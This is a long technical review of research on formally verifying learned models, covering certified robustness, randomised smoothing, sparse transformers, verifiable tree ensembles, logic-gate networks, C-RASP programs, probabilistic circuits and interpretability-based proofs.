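For input changes of up to 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.4 per cent, achieved by SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits for input changes of this size.

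A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. Suppose a network f chooses between two labels by the sign of its score. If the score is 0.5 and K is 1, no change to the input smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. In general, the label stays the same for any change smaller than |f(x)|/K, so the proof for each image is a single division, with no branching.

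Finding a good value for K is harder. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper limit, but it may be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the original inputs, so the true constant is 1. Using 4 instead of 1 shrinks the certified distance to a quarter of what it should be. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this problem because they only rotate or reflect their inputs, which preserves all distances. Each matrix then has a constant of exactly 1, and so does their product.

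An ordinary gradient descent step destroys orthogonality, and earlier methods needed a lot of computation to maintain it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead of adding a correction to it. Because the rotations are small, the first few terms of a series approximate them well, and the method removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

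They also replace convolutions, the filters that usually combine neighbouring pixels, with an operation that shifts some values by one pixel. They prove that a filter acting on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Three quarters of the units in each layer compute an absolute value instead of a ReLU.

This design allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with one and two billion parameters. They measure the length of a change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its colour values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached 57.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy for changes of length up to 36/255. Another network of that size, trained for changes of length up to 1, reached 41.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 22.4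 per cent certified accuracy. BEiT-large, a pretrained classifier with no certificate, classifies 88.6 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

Limits on the length of a change and limits on each colour value are hard to compare, but CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison. Its images have 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 2/255 produces a change of length 111/255, so a certificate for that length would cover everything the per-value limit allows. With extra synthetic training images, Hu and colleagues certified 55.8 per cent at 108/255, just short of that length, with an ordinary accuracy of 92.7 per cent.

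The interval-trained network in the table certifies more images (65.1 per cent), but its ordinary accuracy is only 79.2 per cent. Building the limit into the architecture may therefore reduce accuracy less, although the extra data and the 512 million parameters also helped. A strict proof would have to account for how far the stored, rounded matrices are from being exactly orthogonal.

### A vote over noisy copies

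Randomised smoothing changes how people use a trained network. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image barely affects the distribution of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, the vote is provably stable for changes shorter than

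σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

No one can calculate p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 100 noisy copies all produce the same label. With 99.9 per cent confidence, p is at least 0.933, which certifies changes up to length 0.75. If 10,000 copies all agree, p is at least 0.9993 and the certified length is 1.6.

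The guarantee is statistical because an unlucky sample can lead to a certificate for an image that is not robust. Hu and colleagues say such errors usually occur less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but argue that even this rate is unacceptable where security is critical. They add that each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, so most studies test no more than 1,000 images. A simple checker of the kind Omohundro wanted could not confirm the result from a written proof alone, and would have to repeat the sampling or trust a record of it.

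The guarantee also applies to the vote, not the original network, which may still give a different answer after a tiny change to the input. Engineers who want the guarantee have to deploy the whole voting procedure.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so the procedure usually includes another network to clean them first. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes using a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, on each copy before an off-the-shelf classifier labels it. Carlini and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to certify 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for changes up to length 0.5. This is far more than LipNeXt certifies even for much smaller changes, so accepting a statistical guarantee allows much higher accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, which makes the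 classifier less accurate, and that training the classifier to cope with these errors improves the results.

### Sparse weights and small circuits

Another way to make a network easier to analyse is to remove most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step they kept only the largest entries of each matrix, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many other units, which discourages superposition.

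The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, a set of connected units that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The circuits in these models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

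One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether the model ends quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. In an early layer, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two types. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and confirmed that the model then closes nested lists with one bracket instead of two. They also correctly predicted that unmatched brackets in a comment would cause the opposite error. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

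Small circuits could make proofs easier, because the bounds on a unit usually loosen as it adds up more uncertain inputs, but they are not themselves proofs. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the model. Freezing everything else at its average shows that these nine are enough on the test examples. A proof would have to bound what the other 32 could contribute for every permitted input. The bracket circuit illustrates why covering every input matters, because it performs well on its task even though the model sometimes closes nested lists incorrectly.

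Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones, and have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

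### Whether larger models reduce the cost

The best evidence that scale reduces the loss of accuracy comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them against changes to the image of length up to 1. Increasing the network from 64 million to one billion parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. The share of correct answers that came with a certificate rose only from 57 to 58 per cent. On the full set of ImageNet classes, doubling the network to two billion parameters added only about one percentage point to both ordinary and certified accuracy.

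Larger networks also need more data. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, increasing the size from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Gao and colleagues found that wider weight-sparse transformers had a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but they still need an enormous amount of computation. The interval-trained networks in the table all have seven layers, so they provide little evidence about scale. Accuracy losses shrink with scale in at least one family of networks, but the gap to ordinary classifiers on ImageNet is still more than 30 points.

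Making networks larger has not extended the guarantees to much larger changes. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over an image with 150,528 colour values, moves each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. None of the image guarantees described above covers brightening a whole photograph by ten steps out of 255, and viewing the same object from another angle would usually be a much larger change.

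Certified training can handle more than small changes, because engineers can train against a bound on any property they can write as a formula over a set of inputs. They have done so for the stability of small controllers. They cannot do so for a property they have no formula for, such as Bollig's example of whether a picture shows a dog.

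## Experiments with learned models that are not ordinary networks

In 2021 Omohundro criticized neural networks for wasting computation as well as for lacking guarantees. In MIRI's transcript, he points out that most of a network's weights are irrelevant to any given input, yet the computer processes all of them. A decision tree avoids this waste by making only a few comparisons per input. It checks one feature against a threshold, uses the result to choose the next comparison, and continues until the input reaches a leaf that holds a label. An ensemble of 101 trees, each six comparisons deep, needs at most 606 comparisons and a count of votes. Trees are already a standard choice for tabular data, so they are a fair first test of whether a different representation makes proof easier.

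### Trees that vote

A verifier can check a single tree quickly, but checking the vote of several trees is hard. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that all use the same feature, with thresholds at 10, 12 and 17. The input has the value 11, and an attacker may change it by up to 2. Lowering it to 9 fools the first tree, and raising it to 13 fools the second. The vote is still safe, because no value is both below 10 and above 12, so the attacker cannot fool both trees at once. A verifier that examined each tree separately might wrongly conclude that the vote is unsafe, because it would find that an attacker can fool two of the three.

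An exact verifier therefore has to work out which attacks are compatible, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-complete even if every tree makes only one comparison. In the experiments of *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verification time grew exponentially with model size and ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the data. Replacing a network with trees does not by itself remove the difficulty.

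Calzavara and colleagues removed this difficulty by restricting the trees. If an attacker may change each feature by up to k, they require that thresholds on the same feature in different trees lie more than 2k apart. No permitted change to a feature can then cross thresholds in more than one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and never conflict. The verifier finds the smallest change that fools each tree, then checks whether an attacker can fool a majority within the limit. When the limit applies to each feature separately, the verifier only has to count the trees that can be fooled. The running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

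Ordinary training almost never produces such an ensemble. In preliminary tests, any two trees from a standard forest broke the rule, because they tended to use the same thresholds on the most useful features. The training method therefore grows more trees than it needs, selects those whose thresholds conflict least, and moves the remaining conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If that fails, it discards the tree.

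The table compares ordinary and restricted forests of 101 trees on four two-class tasks, at the largest change tested, which was 0.0006 per feature for web spam and 0.015 for the other three tasks. Where the table gives a range, the verifier ran out of time on some inputs, so the true figure lies within that range.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, restricted | Correct and robust, ordinary | Correct and robust, restricted |
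|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt or dress | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The restricted forests were more robust and easier to check, though on web spam robustness rose by one point while accuracy fell by nine. On the digits, the new verifier took a total of 129 seconds to decide every test image and used 0.03 gigabytes of memory. A leading verifier for ordinary ensembles took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest, used 64 gigabytes and failed on 190 images. Even when allowed ten minutes per image, it failed on 166.

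Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from the crude training method. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, applied the same restriction to boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones and the trees' numerical scores are added together. Their training program excludes any threshold too close to one in an earlier tree. With a limit on the change to each feature, the restricted ensembles were as accurate as ordinary boosted ones on all three tasks they tried, with 97 per cent accuracy on clothing and 99 per cent on digits and web spam. They did not repeat the malware task, where the forests had lost the most accuracy.

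Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification becomes NP-hard again for boosted trees if the limit applies to the total change instead of to each feature. An attacker must then divide the allowed change among the trees, and the effect on the score depends on the tree and the size of the change. In one example, a change of 1 raises a tree's score by 0.1 and a change of 5 raises it by 0.6. Choosing the best combination of changes is a version of the knapsack problem. Their algorithm still checked 500 test inputs in at most eight seconds in every such experiment, and accuracy fell by no more than three points.

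The speed-up depends on the task. For 500 clothing images and the largest change, Calzavara and colleagues' tool took 4 seconds, while the general verifier took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. But on the digits the general verifier was as fast or faster, and they have no clear explanation. Some ordinary tree ensembles are evidently easy to verify even though the general problem is hard, as is also true of ordinary networks.

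The restriction becomes severe as the permitted change grows. For a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can use it if it may change by 0.015, and at most five if it may change by 0.1. The method therefore suits small changes, as certified training does. The task with the most examples was web spam, with 350,000 pages described by 254 features each. The two image tasks were reduced from ten classes to two, and trees are not competitive with networks on full photographs.

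### Networks of logic gates

Like ordinary networks, logic-gate networks have layers and are trained by gradient descent, but the finished model has no weights. It consists of gates that each take two bits and return one, using one of 16 possible operations, such as AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one input is true). The wiring between gates is random and stays fixed during training, which chooses only the operation for each gate.

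Gradient descent cannot choose directly between AND and OR, so during training each gate computes a weighted mixture of all 16 operations, using versions that work on numbers between 0 and 1. For example, a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes a + b − ab. A gate that is 70 per cent AND and 30 per cent OR returns 0.3 for the inputs 1 and 0. The output changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can adjust them. After training, each gate is reduced to a single operation, here AND, and the result is an ordinary Boolean circuit like those that chip designers have verified for decades.

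Binarised networks are closely related. They keep the usual layers but restrict weights and activations to two values, so each unit only counts how many inputs match its weights and compares the count with a threshold, which a circuit can also do. All values in both families are bits, so a proof does not need a margin for rounding.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, tested whether a satisfiability solver can prove properties across all inputs. One property was fairness, similar to Bollig's loan example. Their networks have a group of output gates for each class, and the answer is the class whose gates output the most ones. The confidence is that class's share of all the ones, so four ones for "grant" and one for "refuse" give a confidence of 0.8. The fairness specification is that whenever the confidence exceeds a threshold κ, changing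 only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, does not change the answer.

This specification concerns pairs of people, so the formula contains two copies of the circuit. It requires that the two inputs differ only in the sensitive attribute, that the first answer has a confidence above κ, and that the two answers differ. Any values that satisfy the formula describe two people whom the network treats unequally. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the network is fair above κ for every possible applicant, including those absent from the data. A lower κ gives a stronger guarantee because it covers more decisions.

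Kresse and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets about credit, income, law students and criminal defendants. Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. They searched for the lowest κ at which each network was fair with respect to gender or ethnicity. Within a limit of eight hours, the search succeeded for every network on four of the datasets. On the German Credit dataset, it failed for almost all networks with more than 100 gates per layer. That dataset has the fewest people (1,000) but the most features (16), which suggests that the size of the input matters more than the amount of data.

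In the experiments, enlarging the circuit's output layer made verification much slower, because the solver has to handle comparisons between two counts of ones. Enlarging the earlier layers slowed it only a little, but was a less effective way to gain accuracy. On the income data, the largest network with 150 output gates and bigger earlier layers reached 82.6 per cent, while one with 300 output gates and smaller earlier layers reached 83.4 per cent.

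Little capability was lost on these tabular datasets, where accuracy was similar to that of ordinary networks in earlier fairness studies. In one of those studies, a direct encoding settled only one ordinary network within three days, and the results contained violations and time-outs but no proofs of fairness. However, that study required fairness at every level of confidence, so the proofs may be missing because its networks were unfair. Kresse and colleagues also could not reproduce the running times of their closest competitor, and left out a direct comparison. Their results show that small logic-gate networks are practical to verify, but not how much the gates contribute to this, because nobody ran the best network verifiers on the same property for ordinary networks of equal accuracy.

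Some of the proofs also held only because they applied to no inputs. For robustness on the two-class income data, when the numerical features could move by four or five steps, the lowest safe κ was so high that no input reached it. Kresse and colleagues checked for this and marked the affected results, but a reader who saw only the word "verified" would not have known.

Many satisfiability solvers can also write out a proof that a problem has no solution. A small separate program can then check the proof, which is the arrangement Omohundro wanted.

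Other researchers have trained logic-gate networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, and some have verified the local robustness of related circuits. Kresse and colleagues leave complex image tasks to future work, so the global guarantees apply to circuits with at most 900 gates and 16 original features.

### Programs in place of transformers

Trees and gates classify inputs of a fixed size, but a specification for a model that reads text should ideally cover strings of every length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) proves such specifications for short programs in the language C-RASP. Theorists designed C-RASP to describe what transformers can compute, and they conjecture that it captures exactly the tasks that a transformer can learn from short strings and then perform on longer ones.

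A C-RASP program is a list of rules that the computer evaluates at every position of a string. Each rule gives either a truth value or a count, and the main operation, written #, counts how often a condition has held so far. Four rules decide whether square brackets balance:

- L = number of opening brackets so far
- R = number of closing brackets so far
- V = (L < R)
- D = (#V = 0) and (L = R)

V is true wherever more brackets have closed than opened. The program accepts a string if D is true at the end. For the string `[]][`, L and R both finish at 2, but V is true at the third position, so #V is 1 and the program rejects the string. The bracket circuit in the weight-sparse transformer averaged instead of counting as this program does, so it gave wrong answers on long lists.

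To prove things about such a program, Jiang and colleagues translate it into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes a running total that increases by one whenever its condition holds. A tool called Kind 2 can then look for proofs by induction. For example, once #V reaches 1, each further step adds 0 or 1, so #V never returns to 0 and D stays false however the string continues. The general problem is undecidable, so Kind 2 cannot succeed on every program.

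Jiang and colleagues prove equivalence, which means that two programs accept the same strings, and inclusion, which means that the first program accepts only strings the second accepts. If the second program describes the permitted strings, inclusion is a simple safety property. When a proof fails, Kind 2 often returns a string that shows why.

Learning works by trial and error instead of gradient descent. The search starts with a program, changes one rule, and scores the result by the number of example strings it gets wrong, with smaller penalties for length and unused rules. It uses simulated annealing, which always keeps an improvement and keeps a worse program with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. With the published settings, though, a program that is worse only because it is one unit longer is kept with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the search is effectively hill-climbing.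 Tegmark and Omohundro had warned that a search through programs has no gradient to follow, but it can still succeed when the programs have only a dozen or so short rules.

Jiang and colleagues tried 18 tasks, such as recognising strings in which an a comes somewhere before a b, or in which equal numbers of a's, b's and c's appear in that order. From 1,000 labelled strings of up to 100 letters, the search found programs that were right on all training and test strings for 13 tasks, in under 100 seconds each. On the bracket task, its program was wrong because it misclassified 0.25 per cent of the training strings, though 99.75 per cent accuracy would be excellent in most machine learning.

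Proof made the search better at such tasks. In a second experiment, the search had to find a small program equivalent to a given one, and each counterexample from Kind 2 became a new training string. After 21 rounds it found a bracket program that was proved equivalent, and it succeeded on 15 of the 18 tasks. In a third experiment, the program had to fit labelled examples and satisfy a partial specification, and the search succeeded on 11 tasks within the 300-second limit. For the second experiment, someone had to supply a correct program at the start, which limits what it shows about learning.

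C-RASP cannot express four further tasks. One is parity, deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's, on which the best program scored 83 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 50 letters. On parity, these scored 85 per cent at those lengths and 54 per cent on strings of 101 to 150 letters, barely better than guessing. On a task that amounts to recognising strings of even length, the transformer trained for 18 minutes and scored 69 per cent on the shorter strings and 53 per cent on the longer ones, while the search found a perfect program in under two seconds. The comparison favours the programs because C-RASP has a built-in test for whether a position is even.

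These programs are competitive with transformers only on artificial languages with a few letters, and they can only accept or reject a string. The transformers in the same experiments also learned to sort sequences, with perfect accuracy at every length. Nobody has used the method on ordinary English. It matters to the dispute because it produced a working learned sequence model with guarantees for every input length, which the robustness proofs for transformers do not provide.

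### Probabilistic circuits

Omohundro's own suggestion in 2021 was the probabilistic circuit. The variables from Wentworth's diagram of rain and sprinklers can illustrate it. Suppose half the year is dry and half is wet. On a dry-season day the sprinkler runs with probability 0.6 and rain falls with probability 0.1, independently of each other. In the wet season the figures are 0.1 and 0.5. The probability of any combination of sprinkler s and rain r is

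P(s, r) = 0.5 × P(s | dry) × P(r | dry) + 0.5 × P(s | wet) × P(r | wet)

The circuit for this model has two products and one weighted sum. The probability that it rains and the sprinkler runs is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.055. To find the probability of rain whether or not the sprinkler runs, the computer replaces each sprinkler factor with 1, because the probabilities that the sprinkler runs and that it does not add up to 1. The same pass through the circuit then gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. The same method gives a probability of 0.35 that the sprinkler runs, so the chance of rain on a day when it runs is 0.055/0.35, or about 16 per cent.

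A circuit saves a lot of computation when there are many variables. A full table for 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ entries, and adding up the relevant ones would take far too long. A circuit gives the exact answer in a single pass if each product multiplies only parts that concern different variables and each sum adds only parts that concern the same variables. An ordinary network meets neither condition and usually gives only estimates from sampling.

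A circuit makes it easy to compute how probable an event is according to the model, but a specification usually requires that no permitted input leads to a bad output, even in the worst case. Even finding the most probable combination of values is NP-hard for circuits in general, and becomes easy only under a further restriction. For Omohundro's robot butler, a circuit could prove that the model gives a probability below one in a million to the robot leaving the premises, but the real probability could be higher if the model is inaccurate.

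The rule about products also limits what circuits can express compactly. An attention layer multiplies quantities that depend on the same words, which the rule forbids. No leading language model is a probabilistic circuit, and no circuit appears to have matched a transformer at open-ended text. After five years, Omohundro's candidate is still a good tool for computing exact probabilities, but its general capability is unproven.

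### World models written as code

A learned model can also be a program that predicts what happens next. A language model can read a record of play in a simple game and write code that reproduces the record, then correct the code when a prediction fails. The resulting program is far easier to inspect than MuZero's world model, since its variables may have names like `position` and `door_open`.

A proof about such code guarantees safe behavior only if the learned rules are accurate. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered from 0, and cell 10 is outside the premises. The robot has learned from experience that a step forward adds 1 to its position, and its controller steps forward only from cell 8 or below. Under this rule, it can be proved by induction that a robot starting at cell 0 never passes cell 9. But if the floor is sometimes wet and the robot slides two cells, it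 can go from cell 8 to cell 10. The proof contains no error, but the learned rule leaves out the effect of a wet floor. Reading the code more closely would not reveal that omission, even though every line is readable and every variable has the right name.

Program-form world models therefore address the complaint about unreadable vectors well. They don't answer Yudkowsky's point that a learned model will not match reality exactly, but they make a missing case easier to look for. An engineer who reads "a step adds 1" may well think of a wet floor, but would be unlikely to do so when looking at a weight matrix.

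### Whether the learned structures are "uncommented"

Yudkowsky predicted that automatically learned structures would be "uncommented" and would fit human concepts badly. He applied this to goals as well as beliefs. He told Omohundro that even if a goal were made of elements that programmers could read, people would rely on shaky reasoning to claim that it meant what they wanted. He found it "even scarier" for a system to learn its goal from data and for its operators to decode that goal only afterwards.

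None of these experiments tests the prediction directly, because every property they prove is about inputs and outputs that people had already named. Kresse and colleagues, for example, know which bits stand for gender because they chose the encoding. The objection does not count against components of this kind.

A comparison of malware detectors by Calzavara and colleagues gives some indirect evidence on how learned structures categorize the world. The ordinary forest relied heavily on a few numerical features, while the restricted one tended to use features with few possible values, which are harder for an attacker to shift slightly. Both learned from the same files, so the features they rely on evidently reflect the training constraint as well as the nature of malware. Although both detectors consist of readable comparisons, either would be a weak basis for explaining what makes a program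 malicious.

A program and its English description can disagree, as the transformer programs show. Jiang and colleagues print a program for each task beside an English description. For the task called Majority, the introduction describes strings with more a's than b's, the appendix describes strings with at least as many a's as b's, and the printed program accepts strings with at least as many b's as a's. For the task called Existential, the description asks for at least one a, but the program checks for at least one b. These may be slips in preparing the appendix, and exchanging the letters makes neither task harder. But a verifier that used the printed Majority program as its specification would correctly prove equivalence to the wrong language. These programs are only a few lines long, and experts wrote their descriptions. A learned model with millions of rules would have many more chances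 for such a mismatch, and far fewer readers per rule.

A proper test would need a model that forms its own internal concepts in a world where the experimenters know the truth. One group could train a readable world model on a detailed simulation and have people, or another AI, name its internal variables without seeing the simulator's code. A second group would state safety properties using those names and prove them. The experimenters could then measure how often the proved properties fail in the simulation, and check whether they fail more often for variables the model learned than for those it received as inputs. No published experiment appears to have done this for trees, circuits or programs. Loan tables and bracket strings would not be suitable for this test because a model trained on them would form very few concepts of its own.

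## Experiments in explaining trained networks well enough to prove things about them

Developers can train a network in the ordinary way and then work out what algorithm it has learned. If they recover it, they can run it as code in place of the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, or use it to shorten a proof about the network itself. Both uses depend on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Developers don't have to restrict the model's form in advance, as they do with trees and C-RASP programs, but someone has to understand the trained network.

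### From a recurrent network to Python

In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues built a program called MIPS that automatically translates small recurrent networks into Python. In one task, the network adds two binary numbers. It reads one pair of digits at a time and keeps a hidden state, a short list of numbers that carries information from each step to the next.

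MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. It rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Then it records the hidden states. For the addition task, 10,000 of them form four tight clusters, so the state amounts to two bits. MIPS tabulates how each state and pair of digits lead to the next state, and looks for the shortest formulas that fit the table. For digits s and t and a carry c, it found two rules:

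- output = s XOR t XOR c
- new carry = 1 if at least two of s, t and c are 1, and otherwise 0

This is the carrying method that children learn for decimal numbers. Other tasks need whole numbers instead of bits. If a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between neighboring values is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS interprets the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

Michaud and colleagues then wrote a proof by hand in Dafny that the adder program is correct for any binary numbers. The proof applies to the program, so a rare mistake by the original network would not matter once the program had replaced it.

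MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, which included running totals, logical operations and simple physics simulations. GPT-4 Turbo, which had three attempts to write a program from two example lists, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and neither solved 19. The comparison dates from January 2024 and does not show how current language models would perform. The benchmark also favors MIPS, because Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, and most useful networks make some mistakes.

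MIPS is a narrow method. It translated binary addition but failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7, on balanced brackets, and on the largest number seen so far. In some networks, noise blurred the clusters, and a few wrong entries in the table made the search for a formula fail. Others stored information in continuous quantities that do not form clusters.

The computation needed for the search also grows extremely fast with the number of bits. To decide which cluster represents which string of bits, MIPS tries every assignment, and there are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. Michaud and colleagues call the work a modest first attempt and suggest that better training and better cluster detection would fix many of the failures.

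A successful translation may still be hard to read. For the task of summing the last five numbers, MIPS produced a short, correct Python program whose variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. Nothing in it suggests a sum of five numbers. When MIPS simplified the weights first, it produced another short program that stored the five latest numbers and added them. The two programs do the same thing, but only the simplified one explains the network.

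### Proofs that use the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) kept the trained network and used an explanation of how it works to shorten a proof about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a computer can check them all. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

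The attention layer in these networks gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one lower, then copies the number with the most weight. In a sequence containing 50 and 40, the 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much weight as the 40.

Checking every sequence takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues use the way attention blends its inputs to give a much shorter proof. They show that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones made from the same numbers. These keep the largest number and the last number and contain at most one other value, so each has at most three different numbers. To cover 50, 12, 30, 41, for example, the proof checks sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 41 and 50, 30, 30, 41.

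Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time. They bound the network's parts separately and add up the worst cases, which can make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, for the same y between 0 and 10. The true total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the second part's average effect into the first part before they take the minimums, which gives the exact answer in this example.

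| Method of proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, after moving averages | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

Knowing the mechanism reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and weakened the bound by less than five percentage points. A further 16-fold reduction weakened the bound by another 25 points. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely.

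These theorems cover the whole range of inputs, unlike the robustness proofs for image classifiers, but they guarantee only average accuracy. A bound of 95.3 per cent allows errors on nearly 800,000 sequences, but a safety specification would usually allow none.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is noise that nobody can explain. The matrix that determines attention in their networks has one dominant pattern, which gives larger numbers more weight. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so discarding everything else causes little error.

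This matrix is a product of several others, and multiplying them out is one of the computations that a short proof has to avoid. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each factor separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guaranteed accuracy fell to almost nothing.

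For example, if 10,000 errors of size 0.001 have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1. If they all have the same sign, they total 10. A proof has to allow for 10 unless someone can show why the signs do not line up. The Lean theorem about rounding errors was loose for the same reason.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. If so, better interpretability would not help, because there would be nothing further to understand. The problem appeared in networks with a single attention layer and no ordinary ReLU layers. It is likely to be worse in deeper networks, where each layer can magnify errors from earlier layers.

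### Proofs as a test of explanations

A failed proof can also show that researchers understand a network less well than they thought. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and has to predict the result of doing one after the other, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had each published an explanation of such networks, but they named different algorithms.

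Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In their account, the hidden units come in sets arranged so symmetrically that the network treats every pair of rearrangements alike. To turn this into a proof, they constructed an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, a single run gives the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the wrong ones on every input. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is 5 and these differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also be right on that input.

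They trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them and gave a bound of zero for about half. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while checking every input took 2.20 seconds, and the advantage should grow with the number of rearrangements. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of zero for every network.

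Many of the networks without a useful bound departed from the new explanation, for example by lacking some of the units it requires. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have been looser than necessary. A tight bound is strong evidence for the explanation. The more usual test, which changes parts of a network and observes the effect, was less discriminating, since it gave results in the expected direction even for a network to which the earlier explanation could not apply. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly argues that compact proofs are valuable because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

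A developer who needs only one verified component could work with the 45 per cent success rate by training several networks and deploying one that passes. At that rate, five attempts would give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A sound proof is valid however many networks failed before it. This approach works only if people already have an explanation that fits some of the networks.

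### Circuits that provably match the network

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit on sample inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with weight-sparse transformers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a way to prove that a circuit matches the full network on every input in a region.

The method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The search starts from the whole network, removes one part at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds. Experiments on four small image networks compared this with the same search using sampled inputs instead of proofs. The parts were single units in the handwritten-digit network and whole filters in the other three.

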